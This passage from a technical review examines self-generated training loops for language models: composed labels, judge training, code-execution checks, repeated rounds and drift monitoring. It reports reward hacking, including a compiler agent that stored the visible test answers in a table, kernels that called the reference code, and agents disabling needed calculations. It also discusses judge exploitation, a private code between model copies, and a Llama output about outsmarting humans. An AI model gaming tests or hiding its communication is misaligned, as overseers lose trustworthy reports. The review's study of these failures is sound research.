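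The share of joined labels that were correct fell from 90.6% in round one to 83.6% in round two and 80.6% in round three. When the model labelled the same instructions by writing the whole pipeline directly, 7.9%, 2.0% and 0.5% of its labels were correct in the three rounds. These direct labels were single answers, so the experiment doesn't compare joined labels with a vote among several answers. Over three rounds of training on the joined labels, accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands rose from 5.2% to 88.1%.

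The initial model already had most of this ability. When Shin and colleagues gave it each step separately and joined its answers, it scored 94.9% on the same pipelines, more than the final model scored when given each pipeline whole. The training taught the model to combine, without help, steps it could already do separately, which is useful but different from learning new commands.

The method fails when the parts are unreliable, when the joining rule is wrong or when the labels leave out some kinds of answer. Unreliable parts are the simplest case. In a test on finding routes through a chain of rooms, a model that solved 99.4% of single rooms scored 80.9% on chains of two to thirteen rooms, while a model that solved 79.9% of single rooms scored 19.4% on the chains. How badly errors build up depends on whether they overlap. If each problem has ten parts and the model gets each part right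 90% of the time, the joined label is right for 90% of problems when all the errors fall on the same problems, about 35% when the errors are independent, and none when each error falls on a different problem.

A rule that joins partial answers can produce a wrong label even when every part is correct. Shin and colleagues had a model add long numbers by splitting them into blocks, adding each pair of blocks and writing the results side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, where the blocks give 33 and 77 and the label is 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, so the label is 33105 instead of 3405, because the rule doesn't carry from one block to the next. Without a filter, label accuracy for the longest problems in each round fell from 38.0% to 3.2% over eight rounds, and the final model scored 33.5% on problems longer than those it had started with. With a filter that removed every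 problem needing such a carry, the final model scored 93.7%. It also solved problems of the kind the filter had removed, probably because it had learned to carry within blocks.

The hardest failure to notice comes from gaps in what the labels cover. Shin and colleagues trained a model to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. Their rule makes a new string by joining two others and labels it with the longer of their two longest runs. This label is wrong when a longer run crosses the join. For example, 01111 and 11200 have runs of four and two, but together they contain six 1s in a row. A filter removes such strings, and more than 96% of the remaining labels are correct in every round. But no label can be longer than the longest run in either part, so the model never sees a correct example of a longer run.

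The final model averaged 97.6% on test strings of 11 to 83 digits. Shin and colleagues then tested strings in which a run crossed the middle and was longer than any run in either half. Accuracy dropped steeply as the extra length grew and was close to zero at three digits. The filter made no difference to this result. An audit of the labels or a test on random strings would have found almost nothing wrong, because such runs are rare, so it took a test built around the missing case to expose the failure.

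Training alone can't correct this kind of gap. Shin and colleagues prove that if the missing answers make up a share p of the training examples, a model that never gives those answers loses only p in training accuracy. When p is 0.1%, its accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point. When p is zero, the model gets the same training score as one that solves every case.

The approach also needs someone to supply a way to split each problem and a rule for joining the answers. These are obvious for Bash pipelines but not for most competition problems. Shin and colleagues tested the approach on questions that need several facts in sequence, using splits that people had already written. Even with those splits, only 44.8% of the smallest model's first-round labels were correct, and 65.2% of the largest model's. When the models answered directly, 28.9% and 53.2% were correct.

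### When there is no correct answer

Voting doesn't work for open-ended tasks, because two good essays on the same subject won't match. A training loop can instead use a judge model's score as the solver's reward. This works until the judge's scores no longer separate the solver's better answers from its worse ones. After that, the scores give no useful training signal, and they can reward the solver for exploiting the judge's faults, as the earlier punctuation-only replies show.

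J-Zero therefore trains the judge as well. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its biases, so J-Zero uses pairs of replies in which the way each was made suggests which is better. In one kind of pair, the solver and the questioner reply to the same task, and the solver's reply ranks higher because the solver was trained to answer and the questioner only to ask. In the other kind, the questioner splits the task into parts, the solver answers each, and the questioner combines the answers. The combined reply ranks above the solver's direct reply. This is the same idea as Shin and colleagues' joined labels, except that a model does the joining.

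If J is the score that the judge gives a reply, training reduces

loss = −log σ(J(better reply) − J(worse reply))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.69 when the judge scores the two replies equally and about 0.13 when it scores the better one two points higher.

*J-Zero* reports that the method beat its baselines by an average of 4.2 points on eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three open-ended ones. The method kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero declined after two. The paper attributes this mainly to training the judge, since a frozen judge gave weaker results.

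The assumed ranking of each pair is a kind of pseudo-label, and it can be wrong. The questioner and solver begin as copies of the same model, so at the start neither should answer better than the other. A reply assembled from parts may be longer and more complete without being more accurate, and a judge trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer length. The loop also relies on more outside data than its name suggests, because the judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model for scoring replies.

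J-Zero's questioner gets a higher reward when the judge gives the solver's replies low scores, and a confusing request can produce low scores as easily as a hard one. J-Zero penalizes repeated wording, as R-Zero does, and rejects badly formatted tasks, but neither measure checks whether a request makes sense.

Another option is a game whose rules determine whether the players have won. Suppose one copy of a model describes a secret word without using it, and another copy tries to guess the word. Both earn a reward if the guess is right. The program that chose the word can check the guess, so the game needs no judge or answer key. But the reward measures success at the game, not how clearly the model describes things to people. Two copies that train together could settle on a private code, such as using "blue" for every animal and a second colour to say which animal. They would then guess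 correctly almost every time from clues that people couldn't understand.

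## Checking answers by running code

A wrong majority can label the digit-sum question 15, but a short program that counts through the six-digit numbers prints 21 however the solver votes. Checking answers by running code is the strongest case for a self-generated training loop. The questioner writes programs and an interpreter (the software that runs them) supplies the labels, so the solver's votes don't affect which answers count as correct.

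In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a single model to both write and solve tasks about short Python programs, and they check its answers by running code.

### Three tasks from one program

Each task uses a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. This program counts the six-digit numbers whose digits add up to s:

```python
def f(s):
    return sum(1 for n in range(100000, 1000000)
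               if sum(map(int, str(n))) == s)
```

In the first type of task, the solver gets the program and the input 52 and must predict the output, 21. In the second, it gets the program and the output 21 and must find an input that produces that output. Both 52 and 3 do, so the verifier runs the program on the solver's answer instead of comparing the answer with 52.

In the third type, the solver has to infer the program. The questioner takes an existing program and writes ten inputs and a short message about what the program does. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs. It has to write a program that reproduces the hidden half, so one that only lists the visible pairs will fail.

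The loop starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The base model uses this program to write an initial set of tasks, and then training begins. The questioner's prompt for each new program contains six earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different.

The loop runs each new Python program on its input and rejects the task if the program crashes or returns nothing. It also rejects programs that use forbidden modules, including those for random numbers and the clock. It then runs the program again and rejects it if the two outputs differ. This catches most programs with unstable outputs but can miss one whose output rarely changes. If a program passes, its output becomes the label.

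### How the two roles earn rewards

The solver attempts each new task eight times, and r is the share of attempts that are correct. The questioner's reward is

1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

The questioner earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts and 0.125 if it succeeds in seven. Unlike R-Zero's agreement rate, the success rate r counts only answers that the interpreter has confirmed. The questioner earns −1 for a task that fails validation. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one.

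The formula seems to favour tasks that the solver can barely do, but eight attempts at such a task often all fail, and the reward is then 0. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the questioner's average reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)^8

The expected reward for proposing a task is highest when the solver's success rate, q, is about 26%, so Absolute Zero aims for harder tasks than R-Zero, whose reward peaks at one half. It can do this because an interpreter's labels are no less reliable when the success rate is low.

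### Results and warnings

Zhao and colleagues tested the solver on coding and mathematics benchmarks from outside the training loop. Their 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics. Its average across the two rose from 40.2 to 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best model of the same size trained on human-written problems. The mathematics gain is more surprising because every training task was about code, and models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

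Absolute Zero's lead depends on averaging the two subjects, however. Three models trained mainly on human-written mathematics problems scored between 41.6 and 45.8 on mathematics, above Absolute Zero's 39.1. Its gains also varied with the base model. A 3-billion-parameter coding model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter one gained 13.2, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2, compared with 4.5 from human-written problems.

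The types of task mattered more than training the task writer. A 7-billion-parameter general model reached an overall average of 46.8 with the full method, 45.4 when only the solver was trained, and 43.3 when the only tasks were output prediction. This fits the earlier finding by Deng and colleagues that a frozen task writer can do about as well as R-Zero's trained one.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model, while solving a task, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such loops still need human oversight. One strange passage from a small model is weak evidence of anything like a plan, but it does show a limit of the reward, which depends on the answer and its format but not on what the model writes before answering.

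In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks steadily harder by having the questioner build new programs out of old ones. The questioner often wrote a program that called the old one and returned its result unchanged, so the new task was valid but no harder. In other programs, variables that the solver could see contained information that gave away the answer. Removing those variables lowered performance, so the final version keeps them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the solver still reasons its way to the answer, even though it could read it from the variables. They also saw signs of collapse when they showed the questioner mainly recent tasks, so they chose past tasks uniformly at random instead.

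### Does the solver gain new abilities?

A higher benchmark score can mean that the solver now solves problems its base model never could, or that it more reliably gives answers the base model sometimes gave. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried to distinguish these cases using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a base model solves a problem 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. Training that raises the success rate to 50% therefore increases pass@1 tenfold but barely changes pass@100.

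The 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models did better than their base models at small k. The base models did better at large k, although that difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the loop made existing abilities more reliable without adding many new ones.

Chae and colleagues also argue formally that the loop can't give probability to solutions the base model would never produce. Few solutions strictly meet that condition, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The argument matters for solutions so improbable that they never turn up during training, since a reward can only reinforce an answer the model has produced.

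Other methods may do better. *ReVeal* (Jin et al., 2026) reports that training code agents to verify their own work significantly improves pass@k and extends what the base model can solve. Its training method differs from Absolute Zero's, so the two results don't contradict each other.

To measure difficulty, Chae and colleagues took 800 output-prediction tasks from different stages of training and had the base model and the trained 7-billion-parameter model answer each one eight times. On later tasks, the models succeeded less often and gave longer answers. Each label is the program's actual output, so wrong labels can't explain the lower success rates, and the tasks did become harder for these models. But a program can be hard to trace because of a clever algorithm or because of a lot of tedious arithmetic.

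The models' entropy, a measure of how varied their next-word choices are, fell throughout training. It fell more slowly when the questioner role received no updates, and the questioner's entropy stayed above the solver's. As entropy falls, the models' attempts become less varied, leaving fewer unusual solutions to reinforce. When Chae and colleagues replaced the questioner's reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate, like R-Zero's, accuracy on a validation set fell by 2%.

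### What running the code does not check

Running a program shows what it outputs for a particular input, but not whether the task resembles useful work, whether the tasks cover a wide enough range, or whether a set of tests is strict. The improvement in mathematics is evidence that Absolute Zero's tasks taught something useful, but that evidence comes from outside benchmarks and could not have come from the interpreter.

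When a task includes a description in words, the description may not match the code. Absolute Zero does not constrain the questioner's message. Suppose the message describes the program as counting six-digit numbers with a given digit sum, but the program's range ends at 999999 instead of 1000000. Python leaves out the last number of a range, so the program never counts 999999 and returns 0 for the input 54, where the correct count is 1. If 54 is among the hidden inputs, a solver that follows the message correctly will fail.

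The ten inputs are also tests that the model wrote itself, and they can be too easy. If they are the numbers from 46 to 55, a solver that writes only the formula C(59 − s, 5) gets them all right and earns the full reward, even though the formula gives 3,819,816 instead of 21 for s = 3. Absolute Zero's reward discourages easy tests, because they let more attempts succeed and so lower the questioner's reward. The same reward encourages misleading messages, which make attempts fail. A model that earns reward when its code passes tests it wrote itself has an incentive to write easy tests instead.

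Even a sound test can reward a program that avoids the work. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, to replace reference versions written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A 7-billion-parameter model often just called the reference version, which returns the right numbers. The normalisation in GRPO-style training makes this worse when attempts to write a real kernel fail, because it strongly reinforces a cheat that is the only success in its group. If one answer in a group of five earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so that answer gets an advantage of +2.0, compared with +0.82 for each success when three of five succeed.

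The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, but it still rewrote only simple operations and left the slow ones to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

### Training one model to write and judge code

Other parts of training can also do damage even when the reward comes from good tests. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) adapted SPARK, a method that trains one model both to produce answers and to evaluate them. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter coding model and 311 short Python problems written by people. One run trained the model with GRPO, and the reward was the share of unit tests passed minus a penalty for errors. A second run added two exercises that reused the model's attempts, choosing the better of two programs and repairing a failed program from its error message.

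In both runs, people wrote the tasks and the model's judgements never set the reward, so neither is a self-generated training loop. But both had a training score based on executing code, and both were also tested on HumanEval, an outside set of 164 programming problems. The table compares them after five iterations.

| | Starting model | Tests only | Tests plus judging and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
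| Training pass rate | – | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| HumanEval, single attempt | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Divergence from starting model | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |

Training pass rates rose in both runs. In the second run, the rate rose from 59.3% after the first iteration to 69.6% after the sixth, while the HumanEval score fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. The last row gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It was about 34 times larger in the second run, and the model's training answers shrank from 185 tokens (word fragments) to 95. Batjargal and Tomuro think that the extra exercises, one of which has a one-token answer, pulled the model away from writing full programs.

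The 2.6-point difference on HumanEval is small, about four problems, and each run used a single random seed. Batjargal and Tomuro therefore put more weight on the divergence, but divergence measures change, and a model also has to change to improve. The second run also made more training updates, which could explain some of the divergence. The tests-only run also had a small gap between its training and HumanEval results. Its HumanEval score peaked at 81.6% after four iterations, then fell back to its starting level as the training pass rate kept rising.

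Batjargal and Tomuro also cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues that is closer to a self-generated training loop. One role learned to create bugs and another learned to fix them. Repair improved on bugs the loop generated but got worse on bugs people had written.

### Code agents whose gains disappear outside their tests

To show that such gaps are common, Batjargal and Tomuro cite two figures from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), by Bingchen Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues. The paper studies code agents, which are language models that repeatedly edit and run programs. It reports that reward rose without a matching held-out gain in 73.8% of attempts to optimise GPU kernels and 46.8% of attempts to optimise algorithms. However, the study did not involve training a model. The agents improved code, and the "reward" was the score that guided their search.

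The study gave 43 kernel tasks and 10 algorithm tasks to agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Each run lasted 100 steps and was repeated three times. On kernel tasks, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, and a hidden test measured how fast a full model trained with that kernel. On algorithm tasks, such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and the hidden score covered the full set. The study counted it as reward hacking when the visible score improved but the hidden one did not.

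That definition includes honest work that makes no practical difference. Doubling the speed of an operation that takes up 1% of a model's training time makes training only about 0.5% faster, and measurement noise could easily hide the gain. The 73.8% therefore measures how often a visible gain failed to carry over, and only some of those cases involve an agent exploiting a flaw. The researchers also describe real exploits, such as switching off the calculations needed for training or supporting only a narrow range of input sizes.

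The kernel gap widened from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The study describes this number both as the rate of reward hacking and as the difference between visible and hidden success rates. It also doesn't explain why the number ends below 73.8%, so the rise is more informative than the level. Asking agents to review their own work for hacking gave inconsistent results. With a 15% chance of a review after each step, the hacking rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% gave no improvement. Reviews triggered by each new best score reduced hacking on kernels to 59.1% but raised it on algorithms from 44.1% to 64.8%.

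Selecting agents on a visible score doesn't always make them hack more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a similar kernel test on agents whose surrounding software had been repeatedly rewritten, with a numerical grade determining which versions were kept. The selected agents hacked less, although the grade didn't measure hacking. The researchers couldn't identify which rewrites were responsible.

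In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a simple file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their hidden scores varied widely. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because its visible score was higher.

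Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Adding visible tests that combined features sometimes narrowed the gap between visible and hidden scores. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task, but it grew by 25 points for the C compiler. Tests can also miss a whole category of behaviour. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues examined a separate C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed all of a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, and the suite contained only valid ones.

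## Repeating the loop: early gains and later decline

Developers repeat a self-generated training loop hoping that each round will build on the one before. The first round usually brings most of the gain. After that, some solvers level off, a few keep improving slowly, and some end up worse than their base model.

### R-Zero over ten rounds

Huang and colleagues repeated the R-Zero loop on models of several sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score after one round. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.57 to 48.06, 48.44 and 49.12 over the first three rounds, then fell to 46.52 after the fourth. The first round accounted for 5.5 of the 6.6 points it had gained at its peak. Huang and colleagues concluded that larger models also decline, but later.

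Li and colleagues ran R-Quest, their loop with validity and novelty checks, for ten rounds. Their rerun of R-Zero also peaked in round three, at 49.10, but fell to 34.60 by round ten, 11.57 points below the base model. R-Quest stayed above 49.10 in every round and reached its highest score, 51.92, in round ten, 5.75 points above the base model.

Huang and colleagues give the untrained model a score of 42.57, while Li and colleagues give the same model 46.17. The gap is widest on the Minerva benchmark (38.24 against 51.84). The two teams used different judge models to compare answers with the answer key, which may account for some of the difference. R-Zero's peak is a gain of about 6.6 points or 2.9 points, depending on which starting score is used. The decline holds with either one, because 34.60 is well below both.

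By round ten, almost none of R-Zero's labels were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 49.0% of that round's questions valid, up from 39.5% in round five, but the solver's majority answer was right on only 2.06% of the valid questions, or about two in 97. R-Quest's solver was right 54.69% of the time. The check counted missing answers as wrong, so some of R-Zero's failures may be votes that produced no answer.

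### Do wrong labels explain the decline?

Huang and colleagues considered wrong labels the most obvious explanation for the decline but argued that they can't fully explain it. If they could, one might expect every model to start declining at a similar label accuracy. Instead, the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%.

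The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 70.6% figure describes the round-one labels, which produced the small model's best score. The small model declined in round two, when 53.4% of its labels were correct. The larger model improved in round three on labels that were 48.8% correct and declined in round four, when 42.2% were correct. The labels on which the small model declined were therefore 4.6 points more accurate than those on which the larger model last improved, rather than 22. Each figure appears to rest on 500 questions, so a 4.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

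The explanation does not require a common threshold. How much a wrong label hurts depends on how much it changes the solver, which can vary with the model's size and with which questions the model gets wrong.

The ablations in the R-Quest paper are more informative because they remove one part of the loop at a time. Without the validity check, R-Quest collapsed in the later rounds. Without the novelty check, it declined mildly and stayed above the base model. The decline in this loop therefore seems to come mostly from bad questions and their bad labels, and partly from lost variety.

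### How a vote removes its own corrections

Majority voting can also narrow the range of answers the solver gives. When 15 wins the vote on the digit-sum question, training makes the correct answer, 21, rarer in later attempts. If the solver gives 21 in 30% of attempts, ten attempts include it at least once 97% of the time. If that rate drops to 3%, they include it only 26% of the time. In the other 74% of cases, the vote can't choose 21 because no attempt gave it.

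Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 500 existing mathematics problems with the answers hidden, using a plain majority-vote method called TTRL. Among the problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct attempt fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between training steps 40 and 105.

Single-attempt tests can miss a decline in a model's ability to solve problems over several attempts. After TTRL training on a larger set of problems, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 67.4% to 75.4%, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 89.6% to 86.9%.

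Zhou and colleagues' alternative, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote but changes the rewards. An attempt that matches the majority gets a reward between 0.5 and 1, and one that doesn't gets between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward rises as the reasoning differs more from that of the other attempts. An attempt that answers 21 still gets a lower reward than any that answers 15, but its penalty is smaller if its reasoning is distinctive. EVOL-RL also rewards varied word choices and loosens the limit on how quickly training can make a rare, successful attempt more likely.

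With these changes, the share of wrongly decided problems that still had a correct attempt rose from 45.3% to 55.5% over the same steps. The benefits also carried over to new problems. When Zhou and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and tested on the 2025 one, EVOL-RL raised single-attempt accuracy from the untrained model's 5.5% to 17.1%, while TTRL lowered it to 4.6%.

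These experiments used problems written by people, so they show that self-labelling can narrow a solver's range of answers even when the questions are sound. The narrowing also occurs in ordinary training with true answers, where adding EVOL-RL's three changes raised the sixteen-attempt score on the 2024 AIME by 12.7 points. Narrowing matters more in a self-generated loop, because the next round's labels come from the same shrinking set of answers.

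Zhou and colleagues also prove that rewarding variety need not cost accuracy. Their simplified objective is

average reward + λ × average dissimilarity between two sampled solutions

Without the second term, a model that always repeats one correct solution scores as well as a model that uses several. With it, the best possible model still gives only correct solutions but uses every correct approach, as long as λ is below 1/(2D), where D is the largest possible dissimilarity. Moving a small share ε of probability from correct solutions to wrong ones lowers the reward by ε and raises dissimilarity by at most about 2εD, so when λ is below this limit, the move always lowers the total score.

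The proof assumes that the reward identifies correct solutions, and a loop without an answer key doesn't meet that condition. If the label is 15, the same bonus encourages the solver to find several ways to reach 15.

### Training on generated data

Huang and colleagues suggest that a more fundamental cause may be a form of model collapse. The term became well known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues about models trained on the output of earlier models.

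A model can lose a solution method over repeated rounds of training even if every solution it trains on is correct. Suppose people have written 100 solutions to digit-sum problems, and two of them use the shortcut of starting from six 9s and counting how far the total must drop. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new solutions, each with a 2% chance of using the shortcut. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If that happens and the next model trains only on the new solutions, neither it nor any later model will see the shortcut. If the shortcut survives, it could be lost in the same way in the next generation. If the process continues long enough, only one of the two methods will remain, and there is a 98% chance that the shortcut will be the one that disappears.

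The usual reply is that this result depends on replacing the human data. If each generation instead trains on the original 100 solutions and everything written since, the two human examples of the shortcut stay in the training data. Even if no model uses the shortcut again, two of the 1,100 solutions after ten generations still contain it. On average, the shortcut's share is still 2%.

R-Zero is closer to replacement, since its solver trains only on the latest questions and labels. But it updates an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, so it can keep some of what the base model learned. Its voting also removes minority answers systematically, whereas the shortcut in the example disappears by chance. Huang and colleagues suggest collapse as a possible explanation but don't test it.

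R-Quest adds outside data to its generated data by reusing questions that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled. This may partly explain its stability, but none of the paper's ablations separates the effect of that data from the effect of the validity check.

### Loops that held up, and one that levelled off

In *MM-Zero*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built a loop for models that take images as well as text. A questioner describes a picture and writes an easy and a hard question about it. A second model, the coder, writes code that draws the picture, and the solver answers both questions. The easy question has a known answer and tests whether the picture matches the description. A majority vote supplies the answer to the hard question, as in R-Zero.

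Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The questioner can also use the search engine, and is instructed to support each question and answer with passages it was given or found. The solver is rewarded for matching the questioner's answer rather than one chosen by vote. The questioner gets the highest reward when exactly one of the solver's attempts is correct.

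The table gives average benchmark scores after each round. The two loops use different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row or between rows for the same loop.

| Loop and model | Base | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Zero, Qwen 4B | 50.2 | 53.5 | 52.8 | 53.4 | – | – |
| MM-Zero, MiMo 7B | 50.9 | 55.2 | 56.1 | 56.0 | – | – |
| MM-Zero, Qwen 8B | 50.7 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
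| MM-Zero, Qwen 8B, no reward for varied pictures | 50.3 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 49.4 | – | – |
| Dr. Zero, Qwen 3B | – | 30.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | – | – |
| Dr. Zero, Qwen 7B | – | 36.6 | 37.2 | 36.0 | – | – |

Qwen 8B provides the best evidence of continued improvement in MM-Zero, with a score that rose in every round. But its last two gains, 0.1 and 0.3 points, were smaller than the 0.4-point difference between two measurements of the same untrained model. It is safer to conclude that the model hadn't declined by round five than that it was still improving. The paper's text gives Qwen 8B's round-five score as 56.6, but the table gives 54.5, which matches the average of the ten benchmarks. Qwen 4B gained nothing after its first round. Li, Du and colleagues attribute its smaller gain to the coder, whose code produced a picture only about 40% of the time, compared with 70% for the larger models.

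The fourth row shows a run without one part of MM-Zero's reward, a penalty on the questioner when more than half of a batch asks for the same type of picture. Qwen 8B fell below its base score by round three. The researchers inspected ten samples from rounds two and three and found the pictures converging on a few types that are easy to draw, such as histograms. Although histograms are charts, the model's score on a chart-reading benchmark fell from 76.6 to 68.8. Li, Du and colleagues didn't audit the labels in this run, so worse labels may have contributed.

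Dr. Zero levelled off sooner. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less each round, the 7-billion-parameter model slipped after round two, and further rounds brought little or no improvement. This reverses the pattern in R-Zero, where larger models sustained their gains for longer. An engineering fault may be partly responsible. Yue and colleagues found that the numerical codes representing words sometimes became inconsistent between search steps, which made training unstable, and that this happened more often with the larger model.

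Dr. Zero's best rounds scored 32.6 at the smaller model size and 37.2 at the larger, close to the 32.7 and 38.4 of a comparable search model trained on human-written questions and answers. Its plateau may therefore reflect the limits of the models and the training method more than a fault in the loop.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analysed a simplified loop in which a model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. Each round raises this reward while a penalty keeps the new model close to the previous one. Leaving out sampling error, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

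(old probability)^(1 + β)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a solver gives 15 with a probability of 60% and 21 with 40%, and β is 1. After one round, the probability of 15 is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. After two rounds it is 84%, and after three it is 96%.

Fu and colleagues prove that one round can't be relied on when the model starts out uncertain, but that the effect of this initial uncertainty fades exponentially over further rounds. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. They measure uncertainty with κ, the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. In the example, κ falls from 1.67 to 1.04 over three rounds.

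This counts as success under the theorem even though 15 is wrong. The theorem defines the "optimal" answer as the one the model gives the highest probability, so it guarantees confidence and consistency, but accuracy improves only where that answer is correct.

The other assumptions fit real loops poorly:

- The prompts come from a fixed distribution, whereas R-Zero's questioner changes the questions every round.
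- The most likely answer always leads the next one by some minimum margin. R-Zero picks questions that divide the solver, so that margin can be tiny.
- An "answer" is the whole text of a response. If a solution has 500 tokens and the likeliest token has a 90% chance at each step, the whole solution has a probability of about 10^−23. By the worst-case bound, no practical number of samples would make a single round reliable.
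- The set of models that training can reach includes the ideal one, which developers have no way of confirming for a large language model.

The simplified loop still plausibly explains early gains followed by a plateau. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70% of problems, but a single attempt is right only 50% of the time. Repeatedly training the model towards its most common answer can raise single-attempt accuracy from 50% to about 70%, where it stops improving. Deng and colleagues' proof about majority votes implies a similar ceiling. Neither account predicts that the solver's accuracy will fall below its base model's.

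Going beyond that ceiling requires labels that are better than the model's own most common answers. One way to get them is to build hard problems from easier ones, as Shin and colleagues did. Whether this can continue depends on whether training copies the labels' mistakes or averages them out. If a model solves short problems 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a label joined from two short problems is correct 81% of the time. If training copies the mistakes, the model solves the doubled problems 81% of the time, the next labels are 66% correct and the ones after that 43%. If training averages the mistakes out and returns the model to 90%, each new set of labels stays 81% correct and the loop can go on. Shin and colleagues' Bash model was closer to the second case, since it ended up more accurate than its last set of labels.

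### Is decline built in?

Levelling off seems hard to avoid when a solver learns only from its own preferred answers, but falling below the base model looks more like a fault of particular designs. R-Quest kept its gains for ten rounds with a validity check and collapsed without one. MM-Zero improved with a reward for varied pictures and declined without it. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, freezing the labels likewise prevented the collapse that occurred when the solver kept voting on its own answers.

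But the loops that improved steadily for the most rounds had outside help. R-Quest uses questions labelled by a much stronger model, and J-Zero, which also improved for ten rounds, starts its judge from an existing reward model. MM-Zero needs the least outside help, only a program that draws pictures, but its longest run lasted five rounds. There is not yet good evidence that a loop with no outside labels or judge can keep improving for longer.

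All of these models are small (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), and the evidence about size is mixed. Larger models lasted longer before declining in R-Zero and gained more in MM-Zero, but the larger model declined first in Dr. Zero. The runs are also short. Li and colleagues extended only one model's run to ten rounds, or 150 training steps for the solver. Shafayat and colleagues' solver, which was trained by voting on a fixed set of problems, kept improving for roughly 400 to 600 steps before it collapsed. Steps differ in size between the two experiments, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but a 150-step run could easily end before a slow decline begins.

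## Spotting drift during training and correcting it with outside data

A developer who runs a self-training loop for many rounds needs to notice a decline in real performance early, while a better version of the model is still available. The developer can't detect this decline from the reward, although it is the easiest number to track.

### Why the reward curve doesn't show drift

The loop computes the reward from its own labels, so learning a wrong answer can raise the reward curve just like learning the right one, as with the mislabelled digit-sum question.

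R-Zero's filter makes the curve even harder to read. It keeps only questions on which the solver's own answers disagree, so the solver starts every round matching roughly half the labels, whether it has improved or got worse since the previous round. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025; not the EasyRL team) introduces R-Few, the variant of R-Zero that adds human-labelled examples. The R-Few solver's reward drops sharply every ten steps, when the questioner supplies new questions. Those drops don't mean that the solver has lost ability, and a climb between them shows only that it is learning the latest labels.

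Reward can also lag behind real performance. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that reward trailed held-out accuracy by about 50 to 100 training steps. R-Zero's solver trains for fifteen steps per round, so a similar lag would last three to seven rounds, and that solver peaked after three. Verma warns that the lag differs between set-ups and suggests measuring it by shifting the reward curve in time until it best matches the accuracy curve.

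### What to log after each round

Yang and colleagues recommend separately evaluating a model's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its tasks, because a solver, questioner and verifier can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stops improving. Six measurements cover all three.

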